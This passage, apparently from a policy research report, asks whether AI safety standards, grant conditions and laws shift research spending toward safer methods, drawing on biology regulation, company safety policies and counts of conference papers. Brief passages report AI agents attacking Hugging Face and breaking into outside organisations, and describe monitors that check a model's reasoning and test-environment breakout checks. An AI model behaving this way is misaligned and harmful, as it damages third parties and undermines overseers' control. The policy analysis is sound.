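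A smaller study, the Lund University student thesis *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel. It found no statistically significant change in total AI patents or in the share going to data-saving fields. With only five countries, the thesis could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is a reason for caution about the Oxford result but does not refute it.

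Even if the Oxford result holds, the research did not necessarily move to methods that are safer in Cihon's sense, because a neural network that learns from a small set of records can be as opaque as one that learns from millions. The shift also depended on where companies did business. American or Chinese developers with few European customers had much less reason to change and could continue the research that European firms gave up.

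## Can a standard reach research before there is a product to certify?

European data protection law influenced research because companies wanted to do business in Europe. Much frontier AI research is too far from any sale for this incentive to work. A training run may fail or produce a model that nobody outside the company ever uses, and until it ends, an assessor has no finished product to examine.

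### Distance from the market

Cihon raises this objection himself, arguing that the further an activity is from market transactions, the harder it is to get anyone to follow a standard for it without outside intervention. Carmakers, who are close to the market, follow ISO 26262, a standard for managing the risk of faults in a vehicle's electronics, to satisfy safety regulations and import rules. But a researcher testing a new way to train a neural network sells nothing, so no customer can ask for a certificate. Cihon notes that established safety standards, including those for medical equipment and laboratory biology, do not apply directly to cutting-edge research.

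In a 2022 online comment, he added that standards can hardly influence a field's leaders, because they normally take practices those leaders have already worked out and spread them to everyone else. He didn't think this ruled out standards for aligning advanced AI with human intentions, but he thought such standards would have to depart from that usual process.

A standard that raises minimum safety practices could still shift some research funding. Cihon wrote in 2019 that many laboratories had advanced ambitions and no focus on safety, and a standard might get them to hire their first safety researchers. But if the leading laboratories controlled 90% of research funding and already met the standard, moving half of every other laboratory's budget to safer methods would shift only 5% of the total.

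### A checklist before each experiment

Cihon proposes a process standard for research itself. In its simplest version, researchers would complete a checklist before starting a project. They would record precisely what the system is supposed to do, what they have done to make it robust, and how they will check that it behaves as intended. A software package could require these answers before it let anyone train a model.

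In the more developed version, an outside body would certify laboratories. One standard would define high-risk projects, another would set the precautions for each level of risk, and others would cover monitoring. Inspectors might watch in real time how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware.

The checklist takes so little effort that many laboratories might accept it. It might change habits, which is what Cihon mostly hoped for. But it would probably have little influence on funding, because a researcher could complete it as easily for an opaque method as for any other.

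Certification could do more, because an assessor can refuse a certificate. But the refusal matters only if somebody then withholds something the laboratory needs. Cihon suggests that responsible laboratories might gain better public opinion and easier access to talented researchers. Researchers could plausibly put pressure on a laboratory, since it cannot do much without them, but he gives no evidence that they choose employers this way. Funders, who could withhold money, are a more obvious source of pressure.

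### Rules attached to the grant

The United States has attached safety rules to biology grants for 50 years. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They discussed the dangers at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous and prohibited some experiments.

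An institution that accepts NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the NIH guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, including privately funded projects. NIH can withdraw funding from institutions that don't comply. Because the guidelines are a condition of research funding, they cover experiments that are decades away from a product. They don't bind companies that take no NIH money, although many companies followed them voluntarily. Bills to bind private laboratories failed in Congress in the late 1970s.

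The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how scientists adapted to the guidelines. In 1978, a Harvard team took its experiments to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because work with human genes required strict containment. Genentech, then a young company, and its academic partners succeeded first, using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which faced lighter restrictions. The guidelines may have given the synthetic gene an advantage, but they don't fully explain its success, because the chemists were already good at making such genes.

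Governments have also withheld funding to stop particular experiments. In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted about 20 projects. NIH let roughly half of them resume as exceptions, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

In May 2025, a presidential order suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a new policy. It also ended such funding in countries including China and Iran, and violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The president asked for a separate plan for research that no federal agency funds, which grant conditions cannot cover. No controlled study of the pause or the order seems to exist, so it is unclear where the researchers and their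 money went.

### Anthrax, Ebola and the price of compliance

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted research on "select agents", the microbes and toxins most useful as weapons. The rules apply to the material, regardless of who funds the research. According to NIH's *USA Patriot Act*, a page of its grants policy, "restricted persons" may not possess, ship or receive a listed agent, so private laboratories must also comply.

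*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined research on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws. The field grew after 2002, with more papers and authors and more institutions working together, although the researchers had expected damage. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but decreased in part of the anthrax research.

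The damage was a higher cost per paper. Elizabeth Casman, who led the analysis, said in The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards. CMU Portugal's summary, *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act*, reports an overall two- to fivefold increase in the cost per paper.

The laws probably do not explain all of that increase. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* points out that the government increased its funding for this research while it tightened the rules. Someone who looked only at the budget might have concluded that the rules encouraged work on anthrax. Some of the new money may have gone into buildings and equipment, and a sudden expansion usually funds weaker projects too. The figures still suggest that a safety rule will not reduce a line of research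 if the funder wants the results badly enough to pay for compliance, and frontier developers want their results very badly.

### Stem cells

The most careful study of a funding condition concerns embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists destroy an embryo when they create a new line of these cells. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on lines that already existed. His reason was ethical, but the rule steered research as a safety condition might.

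*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracks every later paper that cited a set of core papers on embryonic stem cells from before the policy. Scientists generally cite the work they build on, so these citations show where follow-up research took place. The control group is the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. That breakthrough came in the same period, but the policy did not affect it.

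American follow-up research on stem cells fell to 35–40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered between 2004 and 2007.

The recovery was uneven. Researchers at elite universities returned almost completely to the expected level, and papers written with foreign partners were less affected than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude from discussions with scientists that elite institutions found other funding, and that collaboration with countries with looser rules offered another way to continue. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy even increased total funding, because it mobilised state governments, industry and philanthropists. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, although nobody can say how much of it American scientists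 would have received if federal money had been available.

The 35–40% figure does not isolate the effect of the restriction. As Furman and colleagues note in an earlier draft, the same policy allowed the first federal funding for this research while limiting how scientists could use the money. RNA interference, the control group, became one of the most exciting fields in biology, so if American scientists rushed into it, the comparison set the expected level too high. The study also counts papers rather than dollars, like most of the studies of regulated industries.

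The condition worked quickly on people who depended on federal grants, but its effect wore off as others found a way around it. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to evade a condition most often when the field is "hot", other funding is available, and researchers disagree with the reason for the rule. The first two are clearly true of frontier AI, and many of its researchers would probably object to a rule against the methods they use.

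### When the funder also runs the laboratory

NIH can impose conditions on biology research because it pays others to carry it out. A frontier AI developer funds and conducts its own research and sells the result, so conditions on federal grants would barely affect it. But its executives can set their own conditions for approving the next training run.

OpenAI has proposed something like this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

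On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The guidelines cover only training. They include checks on training data, attempts to break out of the test environment, records that nobody can alter, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

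This applies at an earlier stage than the company's legal commitments appear to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and EU law, applies risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. It also reported that these requirements slowed the company's releases.

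OpenAI also describes testing, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions. Keeping that reasoning readable is a much more modest goal than building a transparent system, because the text may leave out what actually produced the answer and the network's internal calculations remain as hard to interpret as before. Research on readable reasoning therefore helps a developer monitor an opaque method but gives it no reason to abandon that method.

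### What the pause cost

An internal standard can interrupt research. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security requirements caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used by the tasks it covered.

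Most of this is compliance spending. But OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, while many other projects remained paused, so safety research probably received a larger share of the company's working capacity for a few weeks. This is a small example of what Cihon predicted, though it came from an emergency. OpenAI has published no figures showing whether the share stayed higher.

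The company also judges its own compliance. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither is as independent as a grant agency. An earlier promise gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to its safety team, but no outsider could penalise it for falling short. The team ended up with only 1% to 2%, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026).

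### A common limit for the leaders

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its competitors. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this risk as a reason for common standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

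The proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki wants developers to commit to limits they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

Such a limit would give companies a much better reason to fund safety research than a checklist does. If a developer expects $10 billion from its next model and cannot train it without better monitoring, then research that brings the milestone a year closer is worth a great deal. The limit would also apply to the vanguard, which ordinary standards hardly influence. But the company would be paying for monitoring to carry on with opaque models, as with the safety work that insurers might fund.

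The limits also need a unit of measurement, and OpenAI suggests combining *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten probability has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's concession that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture the improvement a model gains from reasoning step by step. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published. Because perplexity measures capability, developers would still have to agree on how to measure progress in monitoring.

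InfoCom adds that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. An industry body might do some of this work. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Cihon suggested in 2022 that a dedicated body for AI safety could make sense. The leading developers know the research well enough to write a standard for it, but they are the least likely to write one that makes their own methods unprofitable.

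In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the United States prepare to set thresholds for the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This is close to Cihon's idea, but here shifting resources is the purpose of the policy instead of a hoped-for result. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

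### Paying for safer research directly

A government that wants more safety research can also fund it directly, without needing a product, a certificate or a court case. But these grants have been tiny compared with what the industry spends. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and private philanthropists offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems. Britain's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million from public and private partners, and the fund had grown to about £27 million by February 2026. In the first half of that year, Anthropic spent more than £27 million on computing and infrastructure in an average day.

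This comparison is a little unfair, because some of Anthropic's computing serves customers and a good idea can take little money to develop. Grants may matter a lot to universities and small research groups. They could also pay for the exploratory alternatives to opaque AI that Trout doubts insurers would fund. But grants add money for safer research without taking any away from opaque methods.

Arbel would instead reward the developers themselves. He calls this *catalytic regulation*, and its main tool is a tax credit for safety research. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. He argues that pharmaceutical companies already had money, so the act's tax credit mattered because it changed where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of drugs won approval in the following decades. However, the act also gave companies seven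 years of exclusive sales, so we can't tell from this success what a credit would achieve alone.

The laboratory in the earlier example, which has 100 units of its own money and prefers the opaque method O to the transparent method S, can serve as a rough illustration. Suppose the government refunds a quarter of what the laboratory spends on S.

| Policy | Spent on O | Spent on S | Paid by the government |
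|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 25% credit for S | 75 | 33 | 8 |
| Standard closes 40% of O's market | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Both | 52 | 64 | 16 |

The credit increases spending on S by two thirds but barely reduces spending on O. The standard reduces spending on O more. Together they add 44 units to spending on S, compared with 34 if we add up their separate effects, because the credit is worth more to a laboratory that already has a reason to spend heavily on S.

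Acemoglu and colleagues combined a carbon tax with research subsidies in their 2012 model because a tax makes companies pay for present damage but does not reward researchers for discoveries that others will build on later. A government could compensate with a higher tax, but that would reduce consumption more than necessary in the short term. A subsidy rewards those discoveries directly, so the tax can stay lower. For AI, this suggests that a moderately strict standard combined with public research funding could redirect research at less cost than a very strict standard alone.

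Arbel also wants to reward purchases. Businesses might get a 10% tax credit for using certified AI services, including foreign ones, and governments might give developers with a good safety record priority in procurement. These incentives raise Cihon's problem of distance again, because a customer can claim a credit only for a system that already exists. Governments can partly solve this by promising to buy a system before it is built. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. That worked for a product officials could describe beforehand, but it would be much harder to specify an inspectable replacement for large language models.

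The most serious difficulty with the tax credit is deciding what counts as safety research. Arbel acknowledges that many safety tests mostly track a model's general ability, so a company could improve its score by building a more capable model. He proposes outside audits and thinks companies would have little reason to cheat, because they already spend as much as they want on capabilities.

A company could relabel its existing work more easily than that answer implies. If it already spends $100 million on projects it can plausibly call safety research, a 25% credit would give it $25 million even if it changed none of its experiments. The government could limit the waste by giving the credit only for spending above an earlier level. It would still need auditors who can tell whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably is meant to make the model safer or just more useful,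 and such a project will often do both.

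## What have AI standards and laws done to AI research spending so far?

The only randomised experiment on how AI rules affect company budgets appears to be a survey from August 2019. Lee, Larsen and colleagues asked 1,245 American managers to plan their company's use of AI for the following year (*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, 2019). The managers worked in health care, transport or retail, at businesses with at least 50 employees.

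Before answering, some participants read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made companies disclose how they developed their AI systems and how those systems affect safety, bias and privacy. Others read about their industry's regulator, existing law such as liability for negligence, or California's privacy law. A control group read that managers need to think about safety, bias and explainability, with no mention of any rule. Differences between the groups should therefore come from the prospect of regulation rather than from a reminder that AI can go wrong.

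Managers who read about the bill planned to use AI in about 16% fewer business processes than the control group. They also divided an imaginary AI budget differently.

| Budget item | Average share, all managers | Change after reading about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 22.4% | 0.1 points more |
| Hiring people to run AI systems | 18.8% | 2.2 points more |
| Training current staff | 16.4% | 2.3 points less |
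| Software from outside suppliers | 15.0% | 1.7 points less |
| AI strategy | 14.6% | 3.0 points more |
| Computing and data | 12.9% | 1.2 points less |

Only the rise in strategy spending is statistically significant by the usual test. The money came mainly from staff training and purchased software, although the fall in software spending could easily be due to chance.

The research share, which matters most for Cihon's claim, hardly changed. The margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the survey could have missed a moderate rise or fall. None of the four texts had a significant overall effect on plans to file AI patents, work with outside researchers or introduce new AI products. Plans to patent rose in health care and fell in retail, but Lee and colleagues compared many combinations of industry, text and outcome, and some differences would appear by chance.

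All four texts made managers rate safety as more important. The bill had no clear effect on how they rated transparency, even though it was largely about disclosure. Brookings' later summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, suggests that managers respond more readily to harms they can measure, such as accidents. That fits the record of pollution limits set in tonnes.

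The experiment is weak evidence about research funding. The managers reported intentions and had no money at stake. Most of them also represent companies that use AI, which choose which systems to buy but rarely decide how developers build them. Even the research row in the table doesn't separate spending by method, so a company could replace all its work on neural networks with work on readable rules without changing the total.

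Brookings acknowledges that users and developers differ, and argues that a rule that slows adoption among users could still push developers to invest in neglected fields. This is the Porter hypothesis again, and a survey of users cannot test it. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), says the extra strategy money would also cover ethical issues. That sounds closer to compliance spending than to research on safer methods.

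### Rules that came late or ask for documents

We can only measure how standards affect budgets if developers have adopted them. The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it, as they do for the environmental standard ISO 14001. It covers responsibilities, risk assessments and records, and a company can be certified whatever kind of model it uses.

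Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and heard that companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but that adoption of international AI standards was generally low. The interviewees gave several reasons. Companies face a confusing number of overlapping documents from industry groups and government institutes. Language models change so often that a certificate may soon be out of date. Some leading developers, including OpenAI, have largely stayed out of the standards committees because their products work well without a shared safety standard.

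Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees for variety and focused on fairness in language models, so their interviews give an informed impression rather than an adoption rate. Nobody can currently calculate that rate, because no public dataset records which companies have adopted which standards. This makes Cihon's claim very hard to test, since researchers cannot compare the research of companies that adopted a standard with that of similar companies that did not.

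The EU planned to give standards more force through the AI Act, under which a company that follows the European harmonised standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gives developers longer to prepare, but it also gives them less reason to expect the rules on time. A laboratory that reorganised its research around the August 2026 date would have spent the money 16 months earlier than it needed to.

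A separate part of the Act has applied to general-purpose models, including large language models, since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes how their developers can comply. Its safety and security chapter is unusual because it deals with resources directly. Companies that sign it promise to give the people responsible for severe risks staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to those risks, and to have management oversee how these are allocated.

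The code sets no minimum amount or share of spending. A developer could satisfy it by paying for more tests of a model it was going to build anyway. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Comparing their research would give only weak evidence of the code's effect, because Meta must still obey the Act itself and any difference between one company and the other three could have many other causes.

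In the United States, states have set most of the binding rules. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly require plans and disclosures, and neither sets how much a company must spend on safety research or which kind of model it must build.

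### Safety's share of AI papers

Little is known about spending, so researchers have counted papers instead. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper accepted from 2019 onwards at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. A language model classified each of the 55,794 papers as about safety or not, based on its title and abstract. The last column below is the total number of papers minus the safety papers.

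| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | All other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,692 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,643 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,518 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,535 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 11,505 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 10,980 |

Between 2019 and 2025, safety's share of AI papers grew about 25-fold. The number of other papers also more than quadrupled, so other work kept growing even as its share fell.

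A separate count gives almost the same result. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The counts agree partly because both reserve "safety" for work on advanced AI and put explanations for ordinary systems, such as a loan-scoring model, in a different category. An explainability standard might well increase work on such explanations without changing either safety figure.

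Safety's share of AI papers has grown more slowly under broader definitions. *Brainrot* (2026) puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. Under the narrower definition, the share at the three machine learning conferences rose about sixfold over the same period. Some of that increase may come from researchers who now describe familiar work on robustness or privacy as AI safety.

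*Brainrot* also shows that most of the new effort went into generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. Papers on generative AI increased from roughly 900 in 2022 to roughly 9,000 in 2025, while safety papers increased from roughly 600 to just over 2,000. Many papers count in both groups, but those years are hard to describe as a move away from opaque methods, because generative AI runs on some of the largest and least understood neural networks ever built.

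*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has the widest count, covering far more than the top conferences. It estimates that safety articles increased by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research.

Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 657 are about interpretability, 457 are about training models to behave as intended, and most of the rest test, attack or protect existing kinds of model. Only 27 belong to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are, which some researchers hope will lead to a safer way of building AI. Nearly all of the growth has therefore gone into making opaque systems safer or easier to inspect. This may turn out to be the better investment, but it differs from the shift Cihon described.

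### Did the rules cause the growth?

The timing makes standards an unlikely cause of the biggest jump, which came between 2023 and 2024. Researchers had submitted all of the 2024 papers by May, when ISO/IEC 42001 was five months old and the AI Act was still three months from entering into force. Some researchers may have anticipated the Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Its release in November 2022, about a year before the safety papers started to multiply, gave researchers a powerful system to study and made the subject famous.

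Dedicated safety funding doesn't explain most of the growth either. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder known for safety work. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The method misses some links, perhaps a tenth of those to organisations, but too few to change the conclusion that most of the new authors came from outside these organisations and funders. They may have moved into safety research out of curiosity, or because of their students' interests or the job market.

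No published study seems to measure how the AI Act has affected the direction of research. The literature on the Act and research is mostly legal. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), for example, is a position paper on how the law's exemptions fit with the practices of AI conferences. Those exemptions are a reason to expect a small direct effect, because the Act doesn't apply to systems developed solely for scientific research or, in general, to work on a system before it reaches the market.

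Comparing countries gives a very rough test. ETO's *AI safety* lists how much the number of safety articles grew in each country between 2019 and 2024. If companies and universities in the EU had redirected their work because of the coming law, the number might have grown faster there than in similar countries outside the EU.

| In the EU | Growth | Outside the EU | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 139% | United Kingdom | 119% |
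| France | 109% | Canada | 137% |
| Italy | 176% | Australia | 177% |

The two groups look almost the same. China's output grew by 365%, while that of the United States, which started much higher, grew by 66%. The Act may still have had an effect, because the figures end only months after it entered into force, they aren't adjusted for the overall growth of AI research, and the law also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the EU's data protection law increased research on explainable AI.

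Silva raises a different possibility, that safety research grew by displacing research on discrimination and other present harms. Safety papers overtook ethics papers during the period, and only 11% of them mention harms that directly affect society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Cihon had hoped that standards would make decisions less biased as well as easier to explain, so he would probably object to such a shift. But the whole field was expanding, so safety papers could have overtaken ethics papers without reducing ethics research.

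### What the leading companies study

Conference papers provide little information about the companies that spend the most. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and asked whether reputation, regulation or usefulness gave companies a reason to pursue each approach.

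| Approach | Papers | Would regulation encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better human feedback in training | 31 | Somewhat, by helping chatbots avoid illegal output |
| Interpretability | 19 | Yes, if laws require explanations |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | Yes, in fields such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Yes, because laws increasingly demand them |
| Safety by design | 2 | Not until it produces promising results |

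The remaining nine of the 80 papers cover other approaches. The largest category, training with human feedback, also has the clearest commercial benefit. It started as a safety technique, but it makes a chatbot much more helpful, so a company would pay for it even if no rule required it.

Regulation can give companies mixed incentives to fund even the research it seems to favour. A developer that understands its models well would have an advantage if the law required explanations, but it might also worry that progress on interpretability would encourage lawmakers to require them. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that deliberately create small deceptive models. Such research could produce evidence for new regulation, or be used in court to show that the company knew about a danger.

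Safety by design, the search for alternatives to deep learning that might be fundamentally safer, is the category closest to Cihon's idea. The three companies published two papers on it in two and a half years. Delaney and colleagues did not expect that to change much, because the work is speculative, does little for current products and is hard to require by law. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to one version of it, so the main support comes from a public grant.

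Those predictions have held up reasonably well where later figures exist. Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to show little interest in deliberately misaligned models and in the risks of several AI systems interacting. By 2026, the three-conference count contained only five papers on the first subject and 45 on the second. The count includes university work, so it is only an indirect check on the companies.

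None of these figures measures spending. A paper may take a student three months or use millions of dollars of computing. Companies also keep some research private, particularly on security, where publishing a defence can help attackers. Outsiders also cannot estimate how much companies spend on building their models, which they would need to know to put safety spending in proportion. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their most expensive models.

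One international reporting scheme does include a section on safety research and investment. The scheme is a questionnaire about the voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has published companies' answers since 2025. Companies answer in their own words and need not give amounts, so a developer can describe its interpretability team at length without revealing whether the team has grown or what share of the company's computing it receives.

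In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House. On average, the companies earned a little over half of the available points overall, but only 17% of the points for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores depend on public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score badly. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a promise alone leads companies to invest much in security.

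### Anthropic's own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably the best test of whether a company's own standard can change what it pays for. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were. Anthropic promised to have stronger safeguards ready before its models reached the next level, and to pause training if the safeguards were not ready.

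That promise gave the company a reason to develop safeguards early. In early 2025, Anthropic published research on classifiers, separate programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests. It presented them as a way to meet the policy's requirements for more capable models. Even an improved version of the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by about 24%, so meeting the requirements this way involved more than paperwork.

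In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the third level of safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model was that dangerous. The safeguards included the classifiers and more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Under a looser policy, the company might have waited for proof of danger before introducing the same measures.

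OpenAI took similar precautions against biological misuse two months later, when it released an agent that could use a computer. By then OpenAI had also written its own thresholds, so its actions don't show what a company without them would have done. The two companies may have acted because of their policies, or because their models had become dangerous at about the same time and neither wanted to be responsible for a catastrophe.

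Anthropic also made its policy easier to meet as the policy began to constrain it. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company stopped requiring its security to protect against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes plans for future safeguards and regular reports on risk. These may keep some pressure on the company, but missing a published goal would hurt it much less than halting a training run.

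The thresholds seem to have brought some safeguards forward, but all the money spent on them went into protecting the same kind of model. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much was spent or which projects lost funding as a result.

Silva suggests that such policies have a wider influence because they determine which evaluations companies build, and those evaluations affect which research gets funded and published. Most of the policies concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and few have a threshold for discrimination. Safety papers neglect discrimination, as she predicts. But if the policies strongly directed research, conferences should also have many papers on the dangers the policies name. The three-conference count includes only three papers on biological risk and 55 on tests for dangerous abilities. Researchers may keep some biological work private, which would explain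 part of the shortage.

### Customers and security incidents

Even without a standard, customers can push developers to spend more on some kinds of safety, because developers lose sales over faults that buyers notice. Customers could also demand certification in their contracts, as large retailers do with their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi think this pressure is weaker for general-purpose AI. A language model has customers in every industry, so no single buyer has much power over the developer.

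Security incidents have had a more visible effect. After several in 2026, including one in which its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move happened within weeks and, unlike most of the evidence so far, shows a frontier developer directly transferring research resources.

The transfer was small next to Anthropic's other spending. If we assume that each engineer costs $1 million a year, the 150 cost $150 million. That is less than 1% of the about $18 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in early 2026. Anthropic has not said which projects the engineers left. Customers also pay for reliability and privacy, so the $150 million overstates the effort that went into preventing serious harm.

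No standard or law required the move. It resembles the shift to lower-dose medical scanners after the overdoses of 2009. An incident can give executives evidence that a danger is real and expensive, while a standard can give them only the claim. An incident also makes the effect of a standard harder to detect. California's law took effect in the same year as the incidents, so a researcher who found higher security spending in 2026 could easily credit the law with an increase that the break-ins caused.

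The two causes can also work together. A company that must report serious incidents to the state is less able to hide them from customers and investors, so it has more reason to prevent them. A disclosure law could therefore increase security research without mentioning research. Testing this would require security budgets from before and after the law, for companies it covers and for similar companies it does not, but developers do not publish these budgets.

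## How can a standard fail to move money, or move it the wrong way?

Developers can adopt a standard in good faith without increasing funding for safer methods, sometimes because the standard binds the wrong company.

### A floor under the wrong company

Most AI products pass through at least two firms. A general-purpose developer trains a model, and a specialist adapts it for a hospital, a bank or a law firm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one of these firms or for both. In the simplest version safety is a single number, and events happen in this order:

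1. The regulator announces the floor.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the general model.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety.

Either firm can walk away, and then both earn nothing. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

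Suppose one unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.50. Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to make sure the product reaches 0.49. The developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference to stay in business. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The table applies the model's formulas to this equal split.

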